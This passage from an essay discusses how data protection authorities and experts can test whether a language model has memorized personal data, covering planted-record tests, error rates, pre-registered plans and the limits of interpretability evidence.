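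A hash doesn't prove that the chatbot was using these weights when Anna asked her question. To prove that, Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an answer to the exact model, its settings and any text it retrieved. There is no standard way to do this yet, so an outside investigator usually has to trust the operator about which version was running.

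They also suggest grading confidence in a conclusion by how much access the investigator had. In their example of the fraudulent financial recommendations, confidence is high for the developer's conclusion, medium for that of the firm running the assistant, and low for that of a regulator who sees only the assistant's behaviour.

These grades are reasonable for finding the cause of an incident but would be misleading for memorization. Mahale had full access to GPT-2 small and still obtained contradictory statements. GEMA's lawyers could only ask ChatGPT questions, yet they obtained strong evidence about some of the songs. An authority should base its confidence on the test's error rate, though better access allows better tests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that their framework is not a validated standard and that nobody has evaluated it across a range of real investigations.

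Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, are more sceptical about examining models. They assessed whether existing forensic techniques could answer the questions investigators might ask about an AI system. They concluded that investigators can obtain a model by ordinary means but need new techniques to determine whether it has memorized particular content. They argue that methods for explaining models have not been evaluated for forensic use and that the uncertainty of the results is unknown, which makes the results hard to defend in court. They advise investigators to begin with ordinary records, such as audit results and version histories, and often to treat the model itself as a last resort.

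That advice suits many investigations but not a dispute over memorization. Records might show that the newsletter with Anna's birthday was in the training data, but only tests on the model can show whether it retained the date. Extraction tests also don't require an understanding of how the model reaches its answers, though Staeves and colleagues assume that finding memorized content does.

### Testing the experts on planted records

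These objections would carry less weight if experts had shown that their methods work in cases where the right answer is known. The Hubble models are well suited to such a test because Wei and colleagues planted invented biographies at random in their training data. Each biography has nine details, including a random identification code that no model could guess.

An authority could give both sides' experts a mix of planted and unplanted biographies without revealing which is which, then count their mistakes. The test has to be fairly large. If an expert examined 40 unplanted biographies and raised no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 unplanted biographies with no false alarms.

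Large tests needn't be expensive, because researchers can plant many sets of records in one training run. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers prepared 29 sets of 4,000 conversations each for a 1-billion-parameter model. They put each conversation from the first set into the training data once, each from the second four times, and each from the third 16 times. They left out another 34,907 conversations for comparison.

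Planted data can also test claims about where a model stores information. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test called INJ, in which researchers insert new information into chosen weights and check whether a method finds those weights. Several methods did well. But in a companion test on text that models had already memorized, removing the neurons these methods identified also tended to damage the memory of other texts. Success on INJ shows that a method can find information inserted in one place, but ordinary training may spread information much more widely.

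The Hubble models are much smaller than commercial ones and were trained on far less text, at most 500 billion tokens. An error rate that an expert measures on Hubble might therefore be lower than the method's error rate on a commercial model. But if a method failed on Hubble, there would be little reason to trust it on a larger model.

Experts can also fix their analysis plans in advance. Mahale did this before the main experiment, and drafted two abstracts so that neither outcome could later be presented as a surprise. A fixed plan prevents an expert from trying hundreds of settings and reporting the most favourable one. Two experts may still choose different plans, so an authority should ask both sides to agree on one before they see any results. If they can't agree, each side could run the other's plan as well as its own.

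Each side's expert should then repeat the other's tests with the same weights, code and prompts. This exposes errors and undisclosed choices, but it can miss a mistake that both experts share. For example, if neither knew that the training data contained another copy of the club newsletter, both would misread the comparison with a retrained model.

### Is a model's behaviour enough?

Relying only on a model's outputs and the probabilities it assigns would avoid most of these problems. A major advantage of this approach is that testers can choose the error rate in advance. In the comparison with unseen text that Cooper and colleagues use, for example, a passage that is no different from 999 unseen ones will outrank them all by chance only once in 1,000 tests. Nobody can yet give a comparable error rate for the claim that a particular circuit in a commercial model holds a particular text.

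Evidence from behaviour can also be bad. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a study for counting matches of only five words as memorized and skipping the usual checks for false positives. In 24 of its 243 results, the study reported that a model had memorized between 20% and 51% of a book, although no single output matched the relevant excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. The criticism is convincing because five-word phrases often match by chance. But the remedy is to require longer matches and compare the results with those for unseen text, and neither step depends on a theory of how the model works.

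For a complaint like Anna's, the model's behaviour is usually enough evidence, but it is less helpful when a developer claims that something is absent. In principle, inspecting the model's internals could show whether a birthday the model never outputs is missing from the weights or just hard to extract. In practice, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes verifying that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism as a "largely unsolved" problem, even when the weights are public. The paper is not about personal data, but there is no obvious reason why verifying the absence of one date of birth should be easier. If a developer's only evidence of anonymity is that its experts looked inside the model and found nothing, an authority should give that evidence little weight.

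No data protection authority appears to have relied on a circuit, a probe or any other interpretation of a model's internals in a published decision. Hamburg's authority, for example, based its assessment of LLMoin on the safeguards around the model. Authorities don't publish everything, so there may be unpublished cases in which one relied on evidence from a model's internals.

Internal methods are most likely to withstand challenge when they lead to an output that everyone can check. For example, an intervention might make a supposedly cleaned model write Anna's birthday again. Even if the two sides never agree on why it worked, both can repeat it and make the same change in a model that never trained on the date. If only the cleaned model produces her birthday, the developer will find it hard to argue that the date is gone.
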